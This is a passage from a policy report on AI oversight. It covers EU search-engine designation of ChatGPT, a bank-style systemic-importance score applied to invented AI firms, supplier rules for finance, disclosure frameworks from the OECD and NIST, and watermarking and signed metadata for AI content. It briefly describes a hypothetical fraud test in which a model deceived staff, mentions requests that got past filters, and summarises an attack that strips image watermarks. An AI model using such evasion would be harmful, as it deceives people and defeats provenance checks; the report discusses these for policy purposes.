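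A narrow reading has precedents. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, and Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* reports that WhatsApp's designation covers only its public channels. But separating ChatGPT's searches from its conversations is much more artificial, because they share a text box and usually a model, while WhatsApp's private messages pass between people in a separate part of the app.

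Lorente and Gardhouse would cover both. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as a search engine even when it answers from memory, and that its stored knowledge works somewhat like an index. This stretches the definition a long way, because a model without web access searches no websites and usually cannot trace its answer to a particular page.

Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a better route through Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a designated service to assess risks from its "related systems" too. The chat function could be one of these. The European Commission has claimed the power to examine related systems "where applicable", but has not said whether they include chat. Even if chat is not a related system, OpenAI could hardly explain why its search answers favour some sources or mislead some users without examining the model that writes those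 answers. The assessment is therefore likely to cover much of the chatbot in practice.

Legal scholar Tobias Mast commented on the classification in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) on 3 September, before the Commission had published the decision itself. He considers the classification reasonable but notes that some provisions of the DSA fit chatbots badly because it was designed for services that carry other people's content. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show how the company interprets the limits, and the Commission's response will matter more than the press release.

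A court may eventually have to decide which of a chatbot's users count towards designation. Amazon and Zalando, an online fashion shop, both challenged their designations and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025. Zalando could not say which of its customers had seen other sellers' products, so the court allowed the Commission to count them all. A chatbot company that failed to separate its search users from the rest could also have all its users counted.

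Designation as a search engine could also affect OpenAI under competition law. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is now plausible that OpenAI could be designated a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, provided it meets that law's separate tests. The Act could also help OpenAI. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must share search data with rivals, including AI services with a search function. Macfarlanes reported in November that Google had appealed.

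### How supervisors score banks

The DSA's threshold is a single user count, so a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts the same as one who asks about chest pain. Financial regulators use a broader measure to identify global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. *Global systemically important banks* (2018) sets out the Basel Committee's method, which is the main precedent for designation criteria written by an international body.

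The method has five categories, each worth 20 per cent of the score.

| Category | What supervisors measure |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and commitments to lend |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on and liabilities to people and firms in other countries |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume |
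| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and certain securities held for trading or sale |

For each measure, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. If a bank has €3tn of exposures and the sample has €100tn, its share is 3 per cent and it scores 300 points for size. Suppose it also scores 250 for cross-border activity, 220 for interconnectedness, 130 for substitutability and 100 for complexity. Its overall score is the average, 200 points.

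A bank that scores 130 or more is systemically important. The Committee sorts these banks into buckets 100 points wide, which determine how much extra capital each bank must hold. This capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The requirement is 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, then 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent for the next three buckets, and 3.5 per cent from 530 points. The Committee meant the top bucket to stay empty and to deter banks from growing further. If the bank with 200 points has €800bn of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €8bn of capital. Another 30 points would move it up a bucket and raise the extra capital to €12bn.

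Supervisors can overrule the score, but the Committee expects this to be rare and wants documented, verifiable evidence. In doing so, they may consider only how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the resulting list every November, after consulting the Committee and national authorities. The 2025 list had 29 banks.

Ignoring the likelihood of failure departs sharply from ISO 31000. A careful bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score. This makes sense for designation, because the list only selects the banks that deserve closer supervision, and supervisors then examine how well each one is run.

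### Three imaginary AI companies

An authority can use the same arithmetic for AI companies if it can find suitable measures. Suppose it compares 12 companies, including three invented ones. Alder runs a popular chatbot, Birch sells models to businesses, and Cedar supplies specialised systems to hospitals, payment networks and power companies. In this example, a critical service is one that could not operate for a day without the company's AI.

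| Invented measure | Alder | Birch | Cedar | All 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 600m | 100m | 10m | 2,000m |
| Business customers | 200,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 1m |
| Critical services that depend on it | 50 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Critical services that would need over 30 days to replace it | 10 | 75 | 250 | 500 |
| Revenue from other countries | $35bn | $20bn | $5bn | $100bn |

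Alder has 600 million of the 2,000 million users, or 30 per cent, which gives it 3,000 points in that category. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Score in basis points | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Business customers | 2,000 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Dependence of critical services | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Substitutability | 200 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
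| Cross-border reach | 3,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total with equal weights | 1,840 | 1,800 | 1,950 |
| Total with users at 30% and the rest at 17.5% each | 1,985 | 1,638 | 1,713 |

With equal weights, Cedar comes first, although it has a sixtieth of Alder's users. Alder moves from second to first if the authority raises the weight of users from 20 to 23 per cent and reduces the others equally. The ranking therefore depends on whether the authority is more worried about false information reaching 600 million people or about hospitals losing a system they cannot replace. Using equal weights does not avoid that choice, and it also counts some of Cedar's customers twice, since a hospital that can't switch supplier appears under both dependence and substitutability.

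The Basel Committee faced a similar problem when banks that dominate payments and custody scored higher than it had intended, so it capped the substitutability score at 500 points. If an AI authority copied that cap, Cedar would fall from 1,950 points to 1,050, and from first place to last. This would be a mistake for AI, because the authority should identify suppliers that critical services can't replace.

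The 130-point cut-off doesn't transfer to AI companies either. It is close to the average score in a sample of about 75 banks, which is about 133 points, but in a sample of 12 companies the average is 833. The nine companies not shown in the table would average 490 points, so nearly all of them could be designated with a cut-off of 130.

Scores based on shares don't reflect growth across the whole sample. If all 12 companies doubled their users, customers and revenue in a year, no score would change, even though society would depend on AI much more. The DSA's fixed threshold of 45 million users does capture such growth. An AI version of the bank method would probably need both a fixed minimum to decide when a company enters the sample and shares to rank the companies within it.

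None of the five categories measures what a model can do. A company with a very dangerous model and 50 customers would score close to zero, so the bank method could supplement the designation of models under the AI Act but not replace it. A standards body could define "critical service" and "time needed to replace a supplier" so that every country measured them the same way. Governments would still have to set the weights and the cut-off.

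### AI companies as suppliers to banks

Financial authorities already have powers over some technology companies, because banks depend on these companies' services. In the EU these powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and report it to their supervisors. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. Their criteria resemble Basel's: the disruption that a supplier's failure would cause, the importance of its customers, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

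In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, with 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This may be partly because a bank that uses a model through a cloud service contracts with the cloud company. The developer may then appear in the register only as a subcontractor, if at all.

A lead overseer can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their contracts with it. Such an order would hurt both the supplier and any banks with no alternative, so the threat becomes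 weaker as banks depend more on the supplier.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The financial regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, require a designated supplier to map the resources behind its services, test its resilience and report serious incidents. The regulators can also give it binding directions, and in this respect their powers are stronger than the EU's. But these powers have no effect until the Treasury designates a supplier, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not yet having done so.

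Both regimes deal with the risk that an AI supplier stops working, but international financial authorities have lately been more worried about attackers using AI. On 31 August 2026, the day of the ChatGPT designation, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors from its chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey. Bailey named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI. The financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises his argument that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system.

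Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models as a priority. He asked financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks, including by rebuilding systems and data from "bare metal" (empty machines). He also wanted critical suppliers to be more resilient, because many firms rely on the same few.

Designating critical suppliers can help with recovery and this concentration, but it does little to prevent the attacks. A criminal can use a model that no bank has bought, and the developer would not appear in any bank's register of suppliers. Bailey's request about the release of models is therefore a matter for rules on models, which financial authorities do not write. The Financial Stability Board says only that it is considering what it can do within its mandate.

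The letter also describes how trouble at an AI company could spread without an outage. AI companies and the large cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, so a fall in the value of one could hurt the others and their shareholders. This is systemic risk in the ordinary financial sense, and Basel's measure of interconnectedness would need little change to capture it.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

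The bank method works because supervisors can obtain the figures. Each year the largest banks complete a common template, drawing heavily on externally audited accounts. National supervisors review the answers before the Committee uses them, and banks with exposures above €200bn must publish theirs. A bank that reports false figures risks penalties from an authority whose staff already examine its books.

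AI companies have no comparable system. OpenAI calculated its figure of 185.6 million users itself, and says nobody should rely on it for any purpose other than the DSA. An international ranking can't be based on figures with that restriction, though the restriction is understandable for a number produced to meet one legal duty. The four other measures in the invented example are even harder to obtain. Few developers publish their number of business customers, and a developer may not know which hospitals use its model through another company's software.

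Even with good data, companies could still try to lower their scores. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed changes to its reporting rules because some banks appeared to shrink their balance sheets shortly before the end of the year, when supervisors measure them, and expand them again afterwards. An AI company could do something similar by moving customers to a subsidiary or counting users by account instead of by person. Averaging figures over the whole year would make moving customers less useful, and a common definition of a user would stop companies from choosing how to count them.

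Supervisors require systemically important banks to hold extra capital because banks usually fail by losing money. Extra capital would not restore a hospital's AI system after a cyberattack, or help a business whose supplier had withdrawn the model it relied on. Designated AI companies would need other duties, such as giving notice before they withdraw a model, helping customers move to a competitor, and rehearsing recovery with the services that depend on them most.

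Governments could follow DORA's approach and start without waiting for AI companies to report. DORA's registers come from banks, which know what they have bought and have little reason to hide it. If hospitals, power companies and telephone networks kept similar registers, recording both the underlying model and the company that sold it, a government could count the dependent services itself. It could then ask developers only for what their customers cannot know, such as how many customers share a data centre.

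## Reporting how AI risks are managed

Hospitals and power companies can tell a government which AI models they depend on, but only a model's developer can explain how it looked for dangers, what it found and why it went ahead with the release. Publishing this information reduces risk only if it leads someone to act differently.

A bank choosing between two suppliers can use their reports to compare how they test their models. A researcher who reads twenty reports may notice that none mentions fraud with imitated voices. After an incident, a regulator or a journalist can check whether the developer did what it promised. Reporting may have some of its effect before anyone reads the report, because staff often behave differently when they expect outsiders to see their decisions. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) make this point in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft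 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### When disclosure works

Readers can compare companies' reports only if the reports answer the same questions about the same kind of subject. If one developer describes a single model and another describes its general policy, a reader can't tell which of them tests more thoroughly. Someone must also be able to check the answers, or a company that exaggerates will look better than one that admits a weakness.

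Readers also need a way to act on what they learn. A business customer can buy from someone else, and a regulator can ask further questions or impose a penalty. The victims in the fraud case have less power, but they could at least take precautions if they knew how often the model's false payment orders succeed.

*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, says documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Legibility can be hard to achieve because a bank's purchasing manager may not understand a table of test scores that satisfies a researcher.

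### The Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in May 2023. By December its ministers had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks and reporting on them publicly. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 promised a way to monitor who applied the code and asked the OECD to design it. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

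The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most of the questions were open-ended. For example, one was about how a company tests whether a model is fit to leave the development stage, and the company could decide what to include in its description.

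The OECD received 25 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework in 2025. The companies that submitted them included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports available by late November. It also draws on a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those who had designed or used the framework. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese, seven were American and none was Chinese. Eighteen had 250 or more employees.

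The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on its models, so at most 11 reports could help a reader compare two models. Bogen and colleagues also found that it was unclear whom the reports were for, which makes it hard to say how they would lead to safer AI.

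Nobody checks whether the answers are accurate. An organisation must attest that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and renew it every year. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not "assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove a company from its public list for acting inconsistently with its report, but it does not look for such cases itself, so it will depend on journalists, researchers or former employees to find them.

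### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Each organisation now states whether it develops models, builds applications or uses AI systems that others have built, and the form shows which questions suit that role. Many questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and read how each one carries it out.

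In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company ticks the testing methods it uses from a list that includes internal red teaming, red teaming by independent outsiders, and public benchmarks. It states whether a government AI institute took part in the testing, which is useful to ask because the institute could contradict a false answer. The company also reports who decides on deployment and what evidence they need.

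The question on thresholds is weaker. It covers how a company defines the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless reduced, but a company without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision process instead. The developers whose safety frameworks gave no probability of harm could therefore answer in full without giving one.

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026). The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI but not Anthropic, which had taken part in the first round. Between June and September, 31 organisations reported, so at least 20 that had pledged had not yet reported. The OECD will use reports submitted by the next deadline, 15 January 2027, in a fuller analysis.

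### What the 2026 reports say about agents

The OECD has published two posts on its website with early results from the 31 reports. *Inside AI risk management* (23 November) covers who reported and how they manage risk. *Governing agentic AI* (1 December) covers AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with some autonomy. Both posts are based on what the organisations wrote about themselves.

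Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have a few agents for internal research, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases.

| Practice reported | Organisations, out of 26 with agents |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| Agents covered in risk management across the system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessed for the whole system, not just the model | 8 |

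The last row is the most interesting because an agent's risk depends on the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to, so testing the model alone can miss most of what could go wrong. One of the eight firms has fewer than ten employees and checks what each AI tool could reach and do without human action, so size is at most one obstacle among several.

The 31 organisations volunteered, and firms with poor practices have the least reason to report, so the results are weak evidence about AI companies in general. The questionnaire also has a tick box for agent-specific practices but no question about whole-system assessments, which organisations had to describe unprompted. Some of the other 18 organisations may do such assessments and not have mentioned them. A direct question in the next version could settle this.

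### NIST's templates

The Hiroshima questionnaire covers organisations, while NIST's draft, published in July 2026, covers individual models and datasets. The draft gives a template for each, with fields that a developer fills in with text, numbers or links. The model template has eight fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The dataset template has seven, including one on what the data contains and where it came from.

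Only the first field in each basic template is mandatory. NIST adds a more detailed "default profile", which divides each field into smaller ones that are required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances. The profile for datasets, for example, requires a developer to disclose any personal information it knows the data contains.

Even under the default profile, a developer could publish a conforming document about a model without giving any test results, because evaluation is only recommended. The rules for datasets are stricter, although it seems that models should have the stricter rules. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, its provider must include a risk analysis, whereas a model's provider is only advised to do so in the same situation.

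NIST calls the document a "zero draft", meaning a text complete enough for a standards committee to start from. It hopes this approach will speed up the work and let it hear from people who would never join a committee. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and chose the topics after public comment. It published an *Extended Outline* (2025) that September and took comments on the full draft until 16 September 2026. It is preparing a second zero draft, on testing, which will offer a general framework rather than particular methods.

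NIST will send the final text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and SC 42 accepts it, the ordinary ISO procedure begins and NIST becomes one of many participants. The project's first 16 months, from the announcement to the July draft, came before that procedure could start, so the zero draft will save time only if SC 42 keeps most of it unchanged.

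### Two answers to one question

Suppose an OECD form or a NIST template asks the developer in the fraud case how it tests for dangerous capabilities. It could write:

> We take dangerous capabilities extremely seriously. Before every major release, internal and external experts carry out rigorous red teaming, and we apply robust safeguards wherever they are needed.

All of this may be true, and it would justify several ticks on the OECD's form. But a reader would not know which model the experts tested, what they were looking for, or what result would have stopped the release. The developer could instead write:

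> In March we tested version 2.1 without its filters. The model could search the web and imitate a recorded voice. It sent one false payment order to each of 400 accounts staff who had agreed to take part in security exercises, and 32 approved the payment (8 per cent, give or take 3 points). An outside laboratory repeated the test on 100 other people, and 11 approved the payment. In January we had set a limit of 5 per cent, so our chief risk officer postponed the release. With the filters on, 14 of 400 new participants approved the payment (3.5 per cent), and she authorised the release in May. We tested only in English.

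A reader can now challenge the company's claims. The margin of error on the 3.5 per cent rate is almost 2 points, so the true rate could still be above the limit. The outside laboratory never repeated the test with the filters on. A bank in Portugal also now knows that nobody tested the model in Portuguese.

Few companies will volunteer the second answer, because it exposes them to all this criticism and the first does not. A standard would have to require the details separately. NIST's default profile for models already has some of the necessary fields.

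| Field | Entry in the informative answer | Status in NIST's default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Version 2.1 | Required, in enough detail to identify the model |
| Test method | False payment orders to accounts staff | Recommended |
| Results | 32 of 400 | Recommended |
| Margin of error | About 3 points | Optional |
| Outside testing and access | A laboratory, 100 people | Optional |
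| Limits of the tests | English only | Recommended |
| Threshold and the date it was set | 5 per cent, January | No evaluation field |
| Decision and who made it | Release postponed by the chief risk officer | No evaluation field |

The two missing fields matter most because they show whether the company kept to a limit it had already set. The method field should also include the model's tools and the number of attempts the testers made, for the reasons that made Sol's and Astra's scores hard to compare.

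NIST's draft also defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. The test that decided the release was run with the filters on, so it concerns something the template doesn't cover. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American non-profit, had already asked for guidance on whole systems after seeing the outline. Amironesei and Dunietz reply that documentation of systems is less mature, and that they have found no principled way to decide which components to include. This is a fair reason to wait, but the OECD's findings on agents suggest that much of the risk lies in what the template leaves out.

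NIST's profiles are a way to add what is missing. Anyone may write one that makes optional fields mandatory and adds new fields for a particular industry or level of risk. A regulator or a group of large buyers could write a profile for dangerous capabilities that requires all eight fields in the table, and SC 42 would not have to reopen the basic template.

### Secrets, small firms and good writing

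Developers object that detailed reports can help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz agree and note that the test results a customer needs can be just as useful to a criminal. In the fraud case, the scripts that fooled the accounts staff and a list of requests that got past the filters would both help fraudsters.

The usual answer is tiered access, in which the public sees a summary and regulators or approved researchers see the rest. The developer could publish the 8 per cent, the number of participants and the threshold without publishing any scripts. But a company can describe anything embarrassing as sensitive. A standard could limit this by requiring the public version to list what the company withheld, why, and which outside body has seen it. The NIST draft goes part of the way by recommending that developers who can't disclose a training dataset still describe the characteristics readers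 are likely to need.

The objection that reporting burdens small firms applies less to completing the OECD's form than to giving informative answers. On its pilot site for version 2.0, the OECD estimates that the form takes about three to four hours to complete. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has also published a guide that explains the purpose of each question and what an answer should contain. NIST expects its templates to save work too, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) mentions their benefit to organisations that could not develop their own.

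But three or four hours is only enough to describe tests that a company has already done. Recruiting 800 accounts staff could take months, and a five-person firm that builds an invoicing tool on someone else's model should not have to do it. The detailed fields should apply to the model's developer, and perhaps only above some level of capability or reach. The small firm would then link to the developer's report and describe what it changed. In version 2.0, organisations can also estimate how much staff time and money they spend on compliance. These estimates would be better evidence on this dispute than either side has now.

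Another concern is that reporting may favour companies that write well. A large company can employ people to make ordinary practice sound impressive, and official guidance on what an answer should contain makes this easier. Tick boxes remove the prose but also most of the information. For example, a company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" after hiring a consultant for one afternoon.

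Fixed fields are a better remedy because a company can't use prose to conceal that a number is missing. Under NIST's draft, a field may not contain information irrelevant to its description, so a statement of a company's values would not belong under test results. A company could still enter a false figure, which only outside verification would reveal.

Putting numbers in fixed fields would also let anyone easily rank the reports without the companies' permission, which some companies would dislike. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections to their proposal for scoring the reports when they interviewed 11 of the organisations in the first round. A ranking would be of little use unless the companies also followed a common test protocol.

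## Marking AI-generated content

Content provenance is information attached to or hidden in a file about how someone made and changed it. An accountant needs it to decide whether a company's AI model made the photograph of broken goods that came with a refund claim, because the company's report on how it tests the model won't help with that.

Standards bodies can help more with marking AI-generated content than with setting risk tolerances or compute thresholds. A mark is useful only if other companies' software can read it, so the makers of image generators, photo editors, social networks and email programs have to agree on where the mark is and what it means. But a developer loses little by leaving its images unmarked, and some customers may prefer them that way, so it usually takes a law to make developers use the agreed format.

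### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, the leading format for signed metadata, and says it has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates.

An image generator that uses the format writes a manifest, a short record stating that AI made the image, when, and with which tool. It calculates a hash of the image, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel does, and adds it to the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate in the file links that key to a company. Anyone can use software to recalculate the hash, check the signature with the matching public key, and look up whether a trusted authority issued the certificate.

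If someone changes the image but not the manifest, the check fails. An editing program that supports the format adds its own manifest, which refers to the old one, so readers can follow the image's history. The signature is very hard to forge, but anyone can delete the manifest, leaving an image that looks like any other.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. To watermark an image, software changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that a detector can find but people can't see. The pattern usually covers the whole picture, so some of it survives cropping. A developer can add the watermark to a finished image or build it into the way the model generates images.

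A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. In one method, a secret key is used to split the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text takes about 50 per cent of its tokens from the favoured halves. If marked text takes 60 per cent, a 200-token passage has 120 favoured tokens, a count that ordinary text reaches by chance about once in 350 times. A 50-token passage has 30, which ordinary text reaches about one time in ten.

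Very short text can't carry a reliable watermark. The EU's voluntary code on marking, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), exempts text shorter than 200 tokens. Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

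Anyone can write software to read a C2PA manifest, but detecting a watermark normally requires the developer's own detector. Releasing the detector publicly lets attackers keep altering an image until the detector no longer finds the watermark, while keeping it private leaves everyone else dependent on the developer to check for one.

### Fingerprints and logs

To fingerprint an image it generates, the developer reduces the image to a compact description that stays much the same after small edits, and stores that description in a database without adding anything to the file. To check a suspect image, the developer calculates its fingerprint and searches the database for a close match. For text, the developer can keep a log of the exact words generated and search it for a match.

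Users can't strip a fingerprint from a file because it is stored in a separate database. But the database grows with every image, outsiders need the developer's help to search it, and logs contain whatever users had the model write, including private text. Bontcheva and colleagues make fingerprints and logs optional and don't accept them as sufficient on their own.

### From the generator to a screenshot

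Suppose a fraudster uses an image generator to make a fake photograph of a crate of smashed glassware to support a false refund claim. The generator attaches Content Credentials to the image, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint.

| What happens to the image | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator saves it | Valid | Present | In the database |
| He crops it in an editor that supports C2PA | Valid, with a new entry for the crop | Usually survives | Usually still matches |
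| He brightens it in an editor that doesn't | Missing or invalid | Usually survives | Usually still matches |
| He uploads it to a site that compresses images | Missing, and most sites would have dropped a valid record too | Usually survives | Usually still matches |
| He takes a screenshot and emails it | Missing, because the screenshot is a new file | Often survives, but weaker | May still match |

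A fraudster can remove a file's signed metadata without intending to, because copying, reformatting or re-uploading the file can be enough, according to Mondaq. For this reason, Bontcheva and colleagues require both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. The metadata can hold a detailed history that anyone can verify, while the watermark holds much less information but lasts longer.

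Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked seven image watermarking schemes in *UnMarker* and cut the best detection rate among them to 43 per cent. An attacker might also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make real evidence look fake.

Evidence about whether marks survive ordinary editing is harder to compare. Signatories of the marking code must test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. But there is no common benchmark yet, and *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that companies will therefore start by relying on their own tests. One company may crop away a tenth of an image and another company half, and both could report that the watermark survived cropping. A test protocol would help here for the same reasons it would in capability tests.

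### How often a detector is right

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) are AI-made. Its detector correctly flags 95 per cent of these, or 9,500, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000, or 9,900. More than half of the images it flags are therefore not AI-made.

| Share of images made by AI | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
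|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

In the first row, a detector that caught every AI image would add only 500 correct flags and leave all 9,900 wrong ones. When AI images are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of AI images a detector catches. The marking code requires companies to measure their error rates on varied samples but sets no maximum.

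This arithmetic favours marks over forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content. A valid signature almost never appears on a file by accident. Bontcheva and colleagues considered forensic detection too immature to meet the legal requirements.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of detectors used. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, describes fact-checkers uploading an image by hand to each AI company's system. If they try 20 independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a real photograph has an 18 per cent chance of setting off at least one. A "signpost", an openly readable mark that software can use to choose the right detector, would avoid most of these checks.

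### Article 50 and the marking code

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce so that software can detect them as AI-made or AI-altered. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly or audibly. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical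 need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. In the refund case, the fraudster is unlikely to label his own photograph, so identifying it as AI-generated depends on the provider's mark.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that this delay did not apply to the other transparency duties. Fines can reach €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

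The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the marking code adequate in July, according to Reed Smith. Authorities will therefore focus on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the law. The code is not a harmonised standard, however, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

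By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, and 103 of them had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Those 103 included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list did not include xAI or Midjourney, which both run well-known image generators.

Signatories must offer a free detector, although small companies may charge for very heavy use. If they replace the detector, the new one must still recognise old marks. If they close down, they must hand their own detector to the authorities, because a bankruptcy could otherwise make millions of marks unreadable. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, through a common way of sending queries, a signpost, a shared detector or something equivalent.

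IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it. C2PA, an industry format, has thus gained much of the force of an official standard without a vote by national standards bodies.

Signed metadata can also expose people. A name or location in the file could endanger someone filming police violence. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to the second draft because companies disagree about what counts as personal data in metadata and would apply the rules inconsistently. The final code discourages including privacy-sensitive details unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. This is an improvement, though companies still have to judge which details are sensitive.

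### Platforms that drop the marks

The code's main gap is on social media. It only encourages platforms and search engines to preserve metadata, and tests from 2025 suggest that encouragement is not enough. The Washington Post posted an AI-made video with Content Credentials on eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers, in the description, that it wasn't real (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled about 30 per cent of them (*Tech platforms promised to label AI content*, 2025).

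Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so current results may be better. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. But a platform can officially support the format and still delete the manifest when it compresses an upload, and only repeating these tests would show whether that happens.

### China's rules

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* give platforms their own duties. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

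| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Signed metadata plus a watermark for most content, under the code | Metadata that identifies the provider and the item; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some published text | Providers label content that could confuse or mislead the public |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve metadata | Must check for metadata and label what they find |
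| Technical detail | Voluntary code | Mandatory national standard |

A Chinese platform that finds the metadata must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The standard sets detailed requirements for visible labels. On an image, for example, the height of the text must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

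Checking at the platform seems the better design, because most people see an image there rather than in the generator. The "suspected" label is the risky part, because a platform using the detector in the first row of the table above would put it on 9,900 real photographs out of every million images.

China also uses its own metadata format. An app that reads only C2PA manifests would miss the Chinese mark, and a company selling in both markets has to write two records into each file. An international standard could remove that duplication without either government changing its rules on who must label what.

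### The work at ISO and ITU

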